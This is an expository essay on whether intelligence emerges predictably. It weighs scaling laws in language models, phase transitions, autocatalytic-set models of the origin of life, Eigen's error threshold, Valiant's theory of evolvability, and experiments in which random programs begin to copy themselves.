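# Is the Emergence of Intelligence Predictable? Scaling Laws and Phase Transitions in Evolution and Machine Learning

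## The claim that intelligence emerges predictably

Some researchers in artificial intelligence, artificial life and complex systems think that intelligence is an expected outcome of certain general processes, much as ice is an expected outcome of cooling water. They see the same pattern in the origin of life, the growth of animal brains and the recent progress of artificial neural networks: a long stretch of undirected trial and error, a sudden change, then growth along a regular curve. If they are right, an observer who knew the conditions could have predicted the result, and might be able to predict what comes next. Their critics think that intelligence on Earth depended far more on luck, or that the curves resemble one another for unrelated reasons.

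The case for predictability has four steps:

1. Blind search means trying variants with no foresight of which will succeed. Given enough variation, it finds a self-reinforcing process, one whose product speeds up its own production. A molecule that copies itself is the standard example.
2. The self-reinforcing process shifts the whole system abruptly into a new regime.
3. Within each regime, and from one regime to the next, measurable quantities follow scaling laws, which are regular relations between a system's size or resources and some property of it.
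4. So an observer who knows the conditions can predict the arrival of intelligence.

This chain combines claims from proponents who hold different parts of it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who founded its Paradigms of Intelligence research group, argues for most of it, beginning with the origin of life. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) considers only neural networks and argues that intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning rules at very large scale. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025) give the longest version in *The Universe Learning Itself*, describing a series of phase transitions from the Big Bang to machine learning, but they disclaim any predictive power across all those scales.

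### Search, blind and less blind

Natural selection works on a population of things that make copies of themselves. The copies vary a little, and some variants leave more copies than others because of traits that their copies inherit. Given time, a small advantage is enough for a variant to spread. A variant that starts as one in a million and leaves 1% more offspring than its rivals each generation will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, unless chance eliminates it while it is still rare, as usually happens.

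All of this presupposes something that already copies itself. Agüera y Arcas thinks computation and randomness together will produce it. A programming language needs, at a minimum, a way to change the state of something and an if-then rule, and he points out that ordinary chemistry has both. "Life is what happens in a universe where computation is possible," he told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, adding that his view was controversial. His main evidence is an experiment in which random programs began to copy themselves, which he and his colleagues describe in *Computational Life* (2024).

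In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas argued more carefully that if the barrier to making a self-replicating program is not that high, one will arise by chance. The argument depends almost entirely on that condition. The experimenters determined how rare a working copier is by choosing a language of eight instructions and tapes of 64 bytes, but the barrier for chemistry on the early Earth could be much higher. Agüera y Arcas believes that it is low, and cites a recently reported short RNA sequence that can replicate itself. That supports his case, though replication in a laboratory does not show how often such molecules form unaided.

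He defines intelligence as prediction and argues that selection favours it, because an organism living among others in a changing environment does better if it can predict what will happen. He told Cashin-Garbutt that he was not even sure life and intelligence were different things, and he sees little sense in calling bacteria or mushrooms unintelligent. On that definition, the emergence of intelligence follows almost directly from the emergence of life. But most people who wonder whether intelligence was bound to appear have in mind something that can do mathematics or build a radio. To explain that kind of intelligence, he turns to symbiogenesis, the merging of simpler living things into more complex ones, as when single cells joined into bodies. Merging gives evolution a direction, since the parts have to exist before the whole, but that alone doesn't let us predict how far the process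 will go.

Training a neural network is a search too, but a much less blind one. A network is a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which determine the output for each input. Engineers choose a loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs miss the target. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that in fact came next. In gradient descent, the usual method of training, a computer works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Singh and colleagues write one such step as

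θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss in each parameter and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

Gradient descent uses the local slope to choose each step, although it can't foresee where the search will end. In evolution, mutations arise without that guidance, and selection acts on them only afterwards. Describing both processes as "blind" therefore makes the successes of gradient descent look like stronger evidence about unguided search than they are.

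Researchers also had to find networks and training methods that benefit from scale. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions that a network has to meet before making it larger helps, including numerical stability and a training procedure that keeps reducing the loss. Simple versions of gradient descent do not meet the second condition, and large-scale training became practical only with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each parameter. Agüera y Arcas thinks design matters less. He says there is no magic in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and that other large networks work in much the same way but less efficiently. The two positions are compatible, because many architectures may work once researchers have learned how to train them.

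### Sudden change and phase transitions

Self-reinforcing growth looks sudden from outside. If one molecule and all its descendants each make a copy every hour, about a million exist after twenty hours, and half of those appeared in the last hour, even though the copying rate never changed.

A phase transition is a stronger idea. It is a qualitative change in a system's collective state at a critical value of some condition. As water is heated at sea-level pressure, its density changes only slightly until 100 °C, where it turns to steam and the density drops by a factor of about 1,600. Magnetised iron loses its magnetisation when heated to about 770 °C. Physicists call the condition they vary, here the temperature, the control parameter. The quantity that registers the change, here density or magnetisation, is the order parameter. A cluster of only a few dozen atoms changes state gradually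 over a range of temperatures, and the range narrows as the number of atoms grows.

Phase transitions in very different materials can follow the same mathematical law. As a magnet's temperature T approaches the critical temperature T꜀ from below, its magnetisation shrinks in proportion to (T꜀ − T)^β. For magnets whose atoms can point only up or down, the exponent β is about 0.33. Water has a similar critical point. Under higher pressure it boils at a higher temperature, and the liquid and steam become more alike, until at 374 °C and about 218 atmospheres their densities are equal. Near this point, the difference in density shrinks with the same exponent, although a water molecule has almost nothing in common with an atom in a magnet.

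Universality in the strict sense means that different systems share the same critical exponents, whatever they are made of, so measurements on one system predict the behaviour of another. Anyone who claims universality for the origin of life or for neural networks needs to identify a control parameter and an order parameter, show that the change sharpens as the system gets larger, and show that the exponents match.

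People also use the word loosely, for different systems that show a similar pattern or arrive at similar solutions. This sense involves no exponents, and the right evidence for it is the same outcome recurring many times from independent starts. Agüera y Arcas gives an example in an essay for the Long Now Foundation. Brain size grew explosively in bats, birds, whales and dolphins, and primates, and he attributes every case to the demands of life in large social groups. This repetition is some evidence, but the starts were not fully independent, because all these animals are vertebrates that inherited a brain with the same basic plan from a common ancestor. Their histories are evidence about what happens to animals that already have such a brain, but they provide very little about whether brains arise in the first place.

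So far, very little of the argument rests on the strict sense of "phase transition". Agüera y Arcas hopes to build a theory of merging on the Smoluchowski coagulation equations, which describe particles that stick together into larger and larger clumps and which do produce a phase transition. He told the Poggio Lab that some of this work was unpublished, that it still had trouble with his team's own self-copying programs, and that the whole subject was "under-theorized". He compared it to thermodynamics after Carnot had analysed the steam engine but before Boltzmann had explained heat by the statistics of molecules. Branwen tentatively applies the term to neural networks. He suggests that a network can memorise examples of addition until there are too many to memorise, at which point "there may be a phase transition" to a part of the network that actually adds. Researchers have since studied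 delayed jumps of this sort under the name grokking. Measurement is needed to determine whether such jumps meet the physicist's definition.

### Scaling

The regular curves in the argument are mostly power laws, relations of the form y = a·x^b. Multiply x by some factor, and y changes by a fixed factor too, whatever the starting point. Branwen's example is the curve for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020:

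loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computing power spent on training. Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.048), or about 0.967, a cut of 3.3%. The next doubling cuts 3.3% of what remains. To halve the loss takes nearly two million times the computation. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* makes the same point without the numbers: power-law scaling is "actually pretty bad", since a model with twice the parameters does not perform twice as well. A curve can be very regular and very slow.

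Branwen thinks small improvements in loss reflect large improvements in ability, and his account of how a language model learns is the best argument for taking the curve seriously. He measures loss in bits per character of text. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7. The loss falls by less as the model learns harder things. A model that always picks correctly between "he" and "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses. Any reasoning needed to predict text as well as a person does must be learned in the last few tenths of a bit.

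From this he draws the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once engineers have an architecture they can enlarge more or less uniformly, they need only train bigger networks on more data. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge, he argues, because it is the easiest way to lower the loss. He contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to the laboratory DeepMind. On that view, size matters, but researchers still have to discover the right algorithms piece by piece, roughly one for each function of a mammalian brain.

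However, the formula predicts only a model's loss, not the loss at which the model will start to do arithmetic or pick up a new task from a few examples, as GPT-3 did. Branwen asks whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, and answers, "Not that I know of." He gives the same answer when he asks whether anyone knows what larger models will learn. He had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but they hadn't bent at GPT-3's 175 billion.

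He writes that GPT-3 halved the loss of its predecessor GPT-2, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But he calculated the first number with base-2 logarithms, while the formula behind the second uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, and the fall is a quarter. This correction makes the puzzle worse, because the quantity that people could forecast changed even less than he thought, while the change in ability was striking.

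Agüera y Arcas told the Poggio Lab that scaling laws "start to look similar" for brains, societies and AI models, and he thinks this is because in each case more parts have come together and work in parallel. This is the weakest part of his version of the claim. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* reports that power laws also appear in extremely simple toy models, for unclear reasons. If even toy models produce power laws, then finding them in both brains and language models is poor evidence that the two have anything deeper in common.

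### Whether, when and in what form

Calling an event "predictable" can mean that we can predict whether it will happen, when it will happen, or what form it will take. Freezing is among the best-understood processes in physics, yet for a bottle of water in a household freezer, we can reliably predict only that it will freeze. Clean water often stays liquid several degrees below zero until a speck of dust or a chance cluster of molecules starts the first crystal, so two identical bottles can freeze at quite different times. Nobody can predict the pattern of the crystals either.

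Agüera y Arcas draws part of this distinction himself. In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation with his colleague Benjamin Bratton, he argues that once people could blow glass, draw filament and make an electric current, somebody was going to invent the light bulb. About a dozen inventors did so at nearly the same time, though they shared a body of science and a market, which makes them less independent than a dozen planets would be. Their bulbs differed in shape and fitting, and which of them caught on was contingent, meaning that it depended on earlier chance events and could have gone otherwise. So he claims that the invention was predictable but the details were not. On timing, he says only that big transitions should become more frequent, because each one leaves more parts for the next to combine, and he gives no dates. His own experience is a reason for caution about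 prediction, because in 2015 his team was building next-word prediction for a phone keyboard, and neither he nor anyone he knew expected that task to lead to general intelligence.

Singh and colleagues divide the question in much the same way. In their account, feedback, modular structure and the combination of small parts into larger ones are common in nature, so it may be unsurprising that some lineages learn to predict and plan. They regard the details of the path to digital AI on Earth as contingent. That path ran through carbon chemistry, one line of primates, the industrial revolution and semiconductors. They leave open whether histories that produce intelligence are typical.

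The opposing views concern different questions. Defenders of contingency, the best known being the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, hold that a rerun of evolution would end differently and might never produce anything like human intelligence. Others, following the physicist Brandon Carter, hold that at least one transition on the way to intelligence normally takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. If so, intelligence could be possible everywhere and still almost never evolve in time. A third group accepts the curves but rejects the inference drawn from them, because many unrelated mechanisms can generate the same curve.

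## Mathematical models of when blind search succeeds and when it fails

Random trial and error produces a sudden change with near certainty in some simple mathematical models, but in others it fails for any population size and length of time possible on a planet. Both kinds of result are theorems or close to it, so only their assumptions are open to dispute. These include how many other parts each part of a system affects, how long the target is, and whether a partial version of it earns any reward.

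### A threshold in random networks

If you draw lines between random pairs of points in a large set, the first lines make small, separate clusters. Around 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that one cluster outgrows all the others once the average point has more than one line attached.

A short calculation gives the size of that cluster. Let c be the mean number of links per point, and S the share of all points that lie in the largest cluster. A point stays outside the cluster only if none of its links leads there. Because the links fall at random, the number that lead from a given point into the cluster follows a Poisson distribution with mean cS, and the chance of having none is exp(−cS). The share of points outside is 1 − S, so

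S = 1 − exp(−cS)

S = 0 is always a solution to this equation, and it is the only one when c ≤ 1. When c > 1, there is also a positive solution, which describes large random networks.

| Mean links per point (c) | Share of points in the largest cluster (S) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |

This is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, with c as the control parameter and S as the order parameter, and it sharpens as the number of points grows. Just above the threshold, S is roughly 2(c − 1), so the exponent is 1. The exponent for a magnet is about 0.33, which shows that two systems can both change abruptly but follow different mathematical laws.

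Someone who adds links one at a time can predict that a giant cluster will form and about how many links it will take, but not which points will belong to it. The equation also doesn't give the date of the change, which depends on how fast the links arrive.

### From networks to chemistry

Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, applied this idea to the origin of life. In the standard version of his model, molecules are strings of 0s and 1s up to length n. A reaction either joins two strings or cuts one in two. The model randomly assigns catalysts to reactions, giving each string the same small probability p of catalysing any given reaction.

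There are about 2^(n+1) strings and about (n − 2) × 2^(n+1) reactions, so the number of reactions per molecule rises with n, from 8 when n is 10 to 18 when n is 20. If p stays fixed as n grows, a larger share of the reactions acquires a catalyst. *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* (2011) describes catalysed reactions appearing singly at first, then in pairs and clusters. After a few more appear, they join into one giant network, much as the points in a random graph do, and that network will contain an autocatalytic set.

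An autocatalytic set is a group of chemicals that together catalyse the production of every member from available raw material. Suppose the raw material is 0 and 1. The string 11 catalyses the reaction that joins two 0s into 00, and 00 catalyses the reaction that joins two 1s into 11. Neither string copies itself, but each speeds up production of the other. (One of them has to form slowly without a catalyst to get things going.)

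*Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel, 2011) gives a precise definition of autocatalytic sets and a quick way to check for them. A set of reactions is autocatalytic if the raw material and the reactions in the set can supply every reactant and at least one catalyst for each reaction. The method starts with all the reactions and lists the raw material and everything the reactions can make from it. It deletes each reaction that has a reactant missing from the list or no catalyst on it, then makes the list again, and repeats until there is nothing more to delete. The remaining reactions form the largest autocatalytic set, and if none remain, no such set exists.

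Critics objected that Kauffman's original argument required far too much catalysis. If p stays at one in 100,000 while n grows to 20, the average molecule catalyses nearly 400 reactions, far more than chemists would expect of a random polymer. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel therefore asked how many reactions a molecule needs to catalyse on average. Simulations indicated that this number only has to grow in proportion to n, and a proof later confirmed it.

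The simulations needed much less catalysis than the proof allows for. At n = 20, the theoretical line gives 32.7 catalysed reactions per molecule for an even chance of an autocatalytic set, which Hordijk and colleagues regard as unrealistically high, but 1.48 was enough in simulations. Part of the gap arises because the proof covers sets that include every molecule in the system, while sets of any size counted in the simulations. Even when only all-inclusive sets counted, though, the required catalysis grew less than half as fast as the theory predicted. The lower figure is more informative, but nobody has checked it far beyond n = 20, because the number of reactions roughly doubles with each extra unit of length.

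The change is abrupt. With p at one in 100,000, autocatalytic sets never appeared for n up to 12 but appeared in 98% of trials at n = 13. This is partly because n is a whole number, and going from 12 to 13 raises the average from about 0.8 catalysed reactions per molecule to about 1.8, skipping the critical range. When the average increases in smaller steps, the chance of a set rises steeply but continuously. In *Autocatalytic sets in a partitioned biochemical network* (2013), which divides the molecules into separate groups, that chance reached 50% at about 1.25 to 1.3 catalysed reactions per molecule and was close to 100% by 1.7. Whether the groups catalysed one another's reactions made little difference. According to *A formal model of autocatalytic sets emerging in an RNA replicator system* (2012), one to two catalysed reactions per molecule are still enough when a catalyst has to match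 the site of the reaction, as complementary strands of RNA match.

The threshold is therefore low and doesn't depend much on the details of the model, but that doesn't show that any real mixture of chemicals reached it. Hordijk and colleagues point out that one in a million is roughly the chance that a random peptide, a short chain of amino acids, binds an arbitrary target. But binding a molecule is easier than catalysing a reaction. In *Evolution before genes* (2012), Vasas, Fernando and colleagues state that no known random polymer chemistry has catalysis as probable as their simulations required, and that random chains of amino acids certainly do not. They also tested side reactions by letting some molecules destroy others. When each molecule had a 0.1% chance of eliminating any other given molecule, large networks still grew, though intermittently. At 1% they stopped growing.

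*Genome Evolution from Random Ligation of RNAs of Autocatalytic Sets* (2021) lists laboratory examples of autocatalytic sets, from a pair of RNA molecules that make each other up to a set of 16. In *Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism* (2020), Xavier, Hordijk and colleagues found such sets within the metabolism of microbes that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. But chemists designed the laboratory sets, and the microbes are the product of billions of years of selection, so we can't infer from either how easily a set forms in a mixture without design or selection.

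### Whether an autocatalytic set can evolve

Even if a set does form, natural selection can improve it only if different versions of it exist and pass on their differences when they multiply. The sharpest doubts about Kauffman's theory concern this requirement.

Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos (2010), in *Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios*, examined a model in which small clumps of molecules grow by attracting more molecules and then split in two. The clumps have no genes and can pass on only their composition, meaning how many molecules of each kind they contain. They solved a small case exactly, with ten kinds of molecule and clumps that start with three molecules, which gives 220 possible compositions. Many clumps turned into some other composition at least as often as they reproduced their own. When they gave an advantage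 to a composition that ranked 196th in frequency, it became about 21% more common and moved up only a few places. Copying was too inaccurate for the effects of selection to build up.

That model differs from Kauffman's because its molecules only clump together and never react to make new kinds. Two years later, Kauffman joined Vasas and colleagues to test his own model. They put the reaction networks inside compartments that grew and divided, and found that the original networks always settled into the same state whatever they started with, so selection had no alternatives to act on. Adding molecules that inhibit one another produced several states, but selection still failed because the networks moved between states or got stuck in one regardless of fitness.

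The approach that worked was allowing rare reactions without a catalyst. Occasionally, one of these reactions produced a molecule that started a new self-sustaining loop, called a viable core. A compartment could gain a core through such a reaction or lose it when it divided, and its descendants inherited the result. Selection could act on this difference. A 1% advantage for compartments without the core considerably reduced the core's frequency, even though the core made compartments grow faster. But new cores were rare, and only 5 of 460 runs showed the lasting growth that comes with one.

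This is a real answer to the objection, and related work supports it. *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012) shows that a large autocatalytic set can contain several smaller ones, which could in principle serve as separate heritable parts. But such sets can store very little information. A core is either present or absent, so it carries one bit. Ten independent cores allow 1,024 combinations, while an RNA molecule of 100 letters has about 10^60 possible sequences. Vasas and colleagues themselves doubt that such networks could sustain open-ended evolution, and think of them as possible scaffolding for genes.

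Experiments have found a further difficulty. Ameta, Arsène and colleagues (2021), in *Darwinian properties and their trade-offs in autocatalytic RNA reaction networks*, mixed fragments of RNA in about 20,000 tiny droplets, creating 1,837 different networks whose members help to assemble one another. They compared networks that differed by one catalyst and measured how far the proportions of the other molecules shifted, on a scale from 0 to 2. When no existing member already does the newcomer's job, the expected shift is

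shift = 2 / (1 + σ/(ne))

where σ is the combined catalytic strength of the existing network, e the strength of the new catalyst and n the number of molecules whose production it speeds up. If σ equals ne, the shift is 1. If σ is nine times as large, it is only 0.2. Densely connected networks grew well and hardly changed, while sparse ones changed easily and grew poorly. So the dense catalysis that makes an autocatalytic set likely to form also tends to make it harder to alter afterwards. Ameta and colleagues wrote that no autocatalytic network then known could support variation, differential reproduction and heredity together without copying a sequence.

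### An upper limit on variation

Molecules that do copy a sequence letter by letter can carry far more information, but they have their own limit, which the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971.

Consider a population in which one sequence, the master, leaves σ times as many copies as the average of its rivals. (This σ is a reproductive advantage and has nothing to do with the catalytic strength above.) The master is L letters long, and each letter has a probability u of miscopying. A copy is then perfect with probability Q = (1 − u)^L, which is close to exp(−uL). The master persists only if σQ is greater than 1, since otherwise errors destroy it faster than its advantage can replace it. Taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

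L < ln σ / u, approximately

If we ignore the rare mutations that restore the master, its share of the population settles at (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1). With a tenfold advantage and an error rate of 1% per letter, a master of 100 letters makes up 30% of the population, one of 200 letters makes up only 4%, and one of 230 letters disappears. The population may survive, but it drifts among sequences and loses whatever information selection had built up. A greater advantage helps little because the maximum length is proportional to the logarithm of σ, so raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles it.

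The "enough variation" in the argument for predictability therefore has an upper bound as well as a lower one. Selection needs some copying errors to produce new variants, but too many errors destroy the useful variants faster than selection can preserve them. This creates a circular problem for the origin of life. Accurate copying seems to need a long, complicated molecule, which could not have persisted unless copying was already accurate. Ameta and colleagues note that the known RNA molecules that copy RNA are more than 165 letters long. To preserve a sequence of 165 letters, the error rate per letter has to stay below about 1.4% if the sequence has a tenfold advantage, or 0.4% if it has a twofold one.

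The limit is less strict in practice than in the formula, because many different RNA sequences fold into nearly the same shape and work about equally well, so some errors do no harm. Too much variety can also keep reproduction from starting before any accurate copier exists. In the simulations in *Limited Sequence Diversity Within a Population Supports Prebiotic RNA Reproduction* (2019), RNA molecules that join and recombine fragments began to reproduce only at intermediate diversity.

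Eigen's calculation also assumes that the better copier displaces its rivals. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, argues that this is often wrong in chemistry. He imagines two mirror-image shapes assembled from the same blocks, each acting as a mould for more of its own kind. Even if one starts out more common, the mixture drifts towards half of each, because the shapes also fall apart and are equally stable. Copying doesn't prevent this, because each mould is a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction in both directions and can't change where it ends. The argument holds only for systems that can reach an equilibrium, and Fischbacher accepts that it may be of limited use where the number of possible molecules is enormous. It does show that self-copying alone isn't enough for a takeover, so a model also has to state where the energy comes from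 and how quickly molecules break down.

The error threshold also prevents evolution from making large changes in a single copy, because it limits a lineage to a few errors per copy. With an error rate of 0.1% per letter, the chance that one copy contains three particular changes is about one in 27 billion. A lineage is far more likely to acquire all three if each change is useful by itself.

### Evolution as a kind of learning

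Charles Darwin made a similar point about the eye, which could evolve only because eyes "vary ever so slightly". But small steps also have to form a path to the target. In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked for which targets selection can reliably find such a path. He had earlier founded the mathematical theory of what machines can learn from examples, and he treated evolution as a restricted form of learning.

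His organism faces n conditions, each of which either holds or doesn't, such as whether a cell is making a certain protein. For every combination of conditions there is a best response, and the list of best responses is the target, f. The organism's current rule is r. Each time r gives the best response the organism gains a point, and each time it doesn't, it loses one. Valiant writes responses as +1 or −1, so the average score, or performance, is

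Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where x runs over the combinations of conditions and D(x) is how often each occurs. A perfect rule scores 1 and a coin flip scores 0 on average.

In each generation, the population tests a limited number of mutants of r, each on a limited number of experiences. If any score clearly better than r, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that scores about the same may replace it. A class of targets is evolvable if, from any starting rule, this process almost certainly gets close to a perfect score for every target in the class. The population size and the number of generations must also grow no faster than a polynomial in n and in the accuracy required. For 100 conditions, n² is 10,000, which Valiant counts as feasible, while 2^n, the number of combinations, is about 10^30, which he counts as hopeless.

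He proved that selection can evolve any rule of the form "respond when all of these conditions hold" if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose a cell should make a protein when conditions 1 and 4 hold, but currently makes it when conditions 2 and 3 hold. Its performance is 0.25. A mutation that replaces condition 2 with condition 1 raises it to 0.5, and another that replaces 3 with 4 raises it to 1. Each correct step improves performance enough for selection to act on. There are only about n² such mutations to try, so the result does not depend on luck.

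The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman then proved that a class of targets is evolvable in this sense if and only if a learner can learn it from correlational statistical queries. Such a learner never sees an individual example. It can only propose a rule and receive an estimate of how well that rule agrees with the target. The theorem, set out in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), is easy to prove in one direction, because selection also receives only an overall score. For the other direction, Feldman showed how to turn any learner of this kind into a scheme of mutation and selection that reaches the same result.

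The theorem is more useful for showing which targets evolution cannot reach than for showing which it can. If no such learner can find a target, no scheme of mutation and selection can either. But where such a learner exists, the matching evolutionary scheme may need mutations tailored to the problem, and real organisms may not have such mutations.

The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry have argued that evolution can partly tailor its own mutations. Genes switch one another on and off, and the strengths of these connections can mutate. In *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, Watson gives the example of an animal that would benefit from being taller. If its forelimbs and hindlimbs vary separately, it needs two mutations, and an animal with only one may be worse off. If earlier selection has linked the limbs, one mutation lengthens all four. Watson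 compares this to training a neural network, which changes the network's connections in the direction that raises its reward. Selection likewise changes the connections between genes in the direction that raises fitness, so a population can get better at evolving.

The comparison between evolution and learning is sound within limits, and it weakens the picture of evolution as permanently blind. But selection can't favour a connection because it will be useful later, and a connection that helped with old problems will help with a new one only if the problems are alike. Watson calls the ability to learn "an inevitable product of random variation and selection" acting on connections. That is too strong as a claim about intelligence, since learning a good way to vary limbs falls far short of evolving an animal that reasons.

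### Targets that selection cannot find

Valiant also identified targets that selection can't reach, the simplest of which are parity functions. A parity function responds when an odd number of certain conditions hold. Suppose those conditions are 1, 4 and 7, and the organism's rule uses only 1 and 4. The rule has two of the three correct conditions, but it agrees with the target exactly when condition 7 doesn't hold, which is half the time. Its performance is 0, the same as if it had used three irrelevant conditions. Every wrong set of conditions scores 0, so selection can't favor the sets that are closer to the right one.

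Using another kind of rule as an intermediate step doesn't help. For any rule, the squares of its performances against all 2^n parity functions of n conditions add up to 1, so it can score 0.1 or better on at most 100 of them. With 100 conditions there are about 10^30 parity functions, and whatever rule a population currently has, its performance on almost all of them is too close to zero for selection to detect. Valiant concludes that either the population or the number of generations would have to grow exponentially with the number of conditions. The proof holds however a feasible organism represents its rule, so it also applies to gene networks that learn.

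Parity is not hard for a learner that can examine individual cases. Each case gives an equation whose unknowns are which of the n conditions count, and slightly more than n cases are usually enough to solve for them all. Selection fails because it adds all the cases into a single score, which loses this information. Neural networks can learn parities that involve only a few conditions, often after a long delay. This does not contradict the theorem, because there are only 161,700 ways to choose 3 conditions out of 100, and a long enough search can try them all.

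Besides parity, blind search can also fail on linear separators, which add up weighted evidence and respond if the total passes a threshold, roughly as a single artificial neuron does. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) cites Feldman's proof that linear separators are not even weakly evolvable if the evolutionary scheme has to work for every possible distribution of conditions. If evolution could not find even something this simple, that would be a serious problem for the claim that intelligence emerges predictably.

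But this result depends on how selection scores mistakes. If a rule can give intermediate responses, and selection penalizes large errors disproportionately more than small ones, then a simple mutation scheme can evolve linear separators under any distribution, as long as the cases to be separated are not too close together. The environment also matters, because a parity target that is undetectable in one environment can be easy to approach in another. If condition 7 holds 90% of the time instead of half, the rule that uses only 1 and 4 disagrees with the target in 90% of cases. The reversed rule therefore agrees in 90% of cases and scores 0.8.

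Valiant suggests that evolution proceeds in stages, each moving "inexorably" towards a target that selection can reach. A target comes within reach through a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and the outcomes of earlier stages. This view partly supports both sides of the debate over whether the emergence of intelligence is predictable. The outcome within a stage is as predictable as proponents say, but the sequence of stages depends on circumstances that the theory does not predict.

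### What the guarantees depend on

Before selection begins, whether blind search can succeed depends on the length of the target sequence. There are about 10^18 RNA sequences of 30 letters. A kilogram of random RNA of that length contains about 6 × 10^22 molecules, enough for about 50,000 copies of every sequence, so if any of these sequences could copy itself, it would almost certainly be present. At 165 letters there are about 10^99 sequences, and a kilogram contains only about 10^22 of them. A self-copier would then turn up only if at least one sequence in about 10^22 could copy itself. Nobody knows the actual fraction, and it cannot be derived mathematically.

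Autocatalytic sets avoid the need for one long molecule, but they require dense interactions. In the models, somewhere between one and two catalysed reactions per molecule make the sudden appearance of such a set nearly certain. The models leave out reaction speeds, energy and most side reactions, and Hordijk and colleagues regard such a set as necessary but not sufficient for life. Chemists could test the assumed level of catalysis by measuring how often random polymers catalyse one another's formation, which would do more to settle whether it is realistic than another simulation.

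For intelligence, the assumption that matters most is graded reward. Agüera y Arcas's definition of intelligence as prediction helps his case, because an animal that predicts slightly better than its rivals will usually eat slightly better too. But rewarding better prediction doesn't ensure that small changes to a nervous system always lead to it. Some abilities may be like the rule about conditions 1 and 4, where each part is useful on its own, and others may be like parity, with no benefit until nearly everything is in place. We can't tell from the mathematics which of these describes language or abstract reasoning. Even where a target is evolvable, a polynomial bound doesn't establish when evolution will reach it. A bound of n^10 generations is polynomial, but for 100 conditions it comes to 10^20, far more generations than could have fit into the history of life.

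## Experiments in which random programs begin to copy themselves

Nobody knows what fraction of RNA sequences can copy themselves, but researchers have counted the programs that can do so in invented programming languages. They have also filled a computer's memory with random programs and waited for one that copied itself to appear. This happened almost at once in some languages and never in others.

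### A soup of random programs

In the *Computational Life* experiment, Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues filled a "soup" with 2^17 (131,072) programs, each a tape of 64 random bytes. They ran the programs in BFF, their extension of the minimal language Brainfuck from eight commands to ten. Four commands move two pointers, or heads, left or right along the tape. Two raise or lower the byte under the first head by one, two copy a byte between the heads, and the last two are brackets that form a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing when executed, so a random tape contains only two or three commands on average.

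Each round, or epoch, goes as follows:

1. The computer draws random pairs of programs.
2. It joins each pair end to end and runs the 128 bytes as a single program, up to a limit of 2^13 (8,192) steps.
3. It cuts the result back into two tapes of 64 bytes and returns both to the soup.
4. It mutates bytes at random, by default at a rate of 0.024%.

Nothing scores the programs, and the computer never adds or removes any. But commands and data share the same tape, so a running program can rewrite itself and its partner. If it happens to write itself over its partner, there are then two copies of it.

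One replicator in the runs has the loop `[{.>]` at its core. These commands move the second head one step left, copy the byte under the first head to that position, move the first head one step right and start again. The copy comes out backwards, but it matches the original because the whole program reads the same in both directions. The loop stops when the first head reaches a zero. An outer loop then subtracts one from the zero, which wraps around to 255, and copying resumes. In a run that the group traced byte by byte, the first replicator appeared around epoch 2,355 and had no such protection against zeros. Zeros spread through the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually took over.

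To detect a takeover without examining every program, the group devised a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = entropy of the byte frequencies − compressed size (both in bits per byte)

The first term measures how hard it is to guess a byte if you know only how common each value is. In a random soup all 256 values are equally common, which gives 8 bits. Compression software can't shrink random data, so the second term is also about 8 and the difference is about 0. If copies of one tape, made up of 64 different bytes, fill the soup, the first term falls to 6 bits. The second falls almost to 0, because the software stores the tape only once. High-order entropy is then close to 6. The group used a value of 1 as the sign of a takeover.

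Of 1,000 runs, 40% had a takeover within 16,000 epochs. In another 1,000 runs that lasted only 128 epochs, three had one. A constant small chance per epoch would produce similar numbers, since a rate that gives 40% in 16,000 epochs gives about 4 in 1,000 in 128 epochs. At that rate, half of all runs would have had a takeover by about epoch 22,000, and a tenth would still not have had one by epoch 72,000. Three takeovers in the short runs are too few to establish that the rate is constant. If it is, then, as with radioactive decay, we can predict what fraction of runs will have had a takeover by a given epoch, but not when a particular run will have one.

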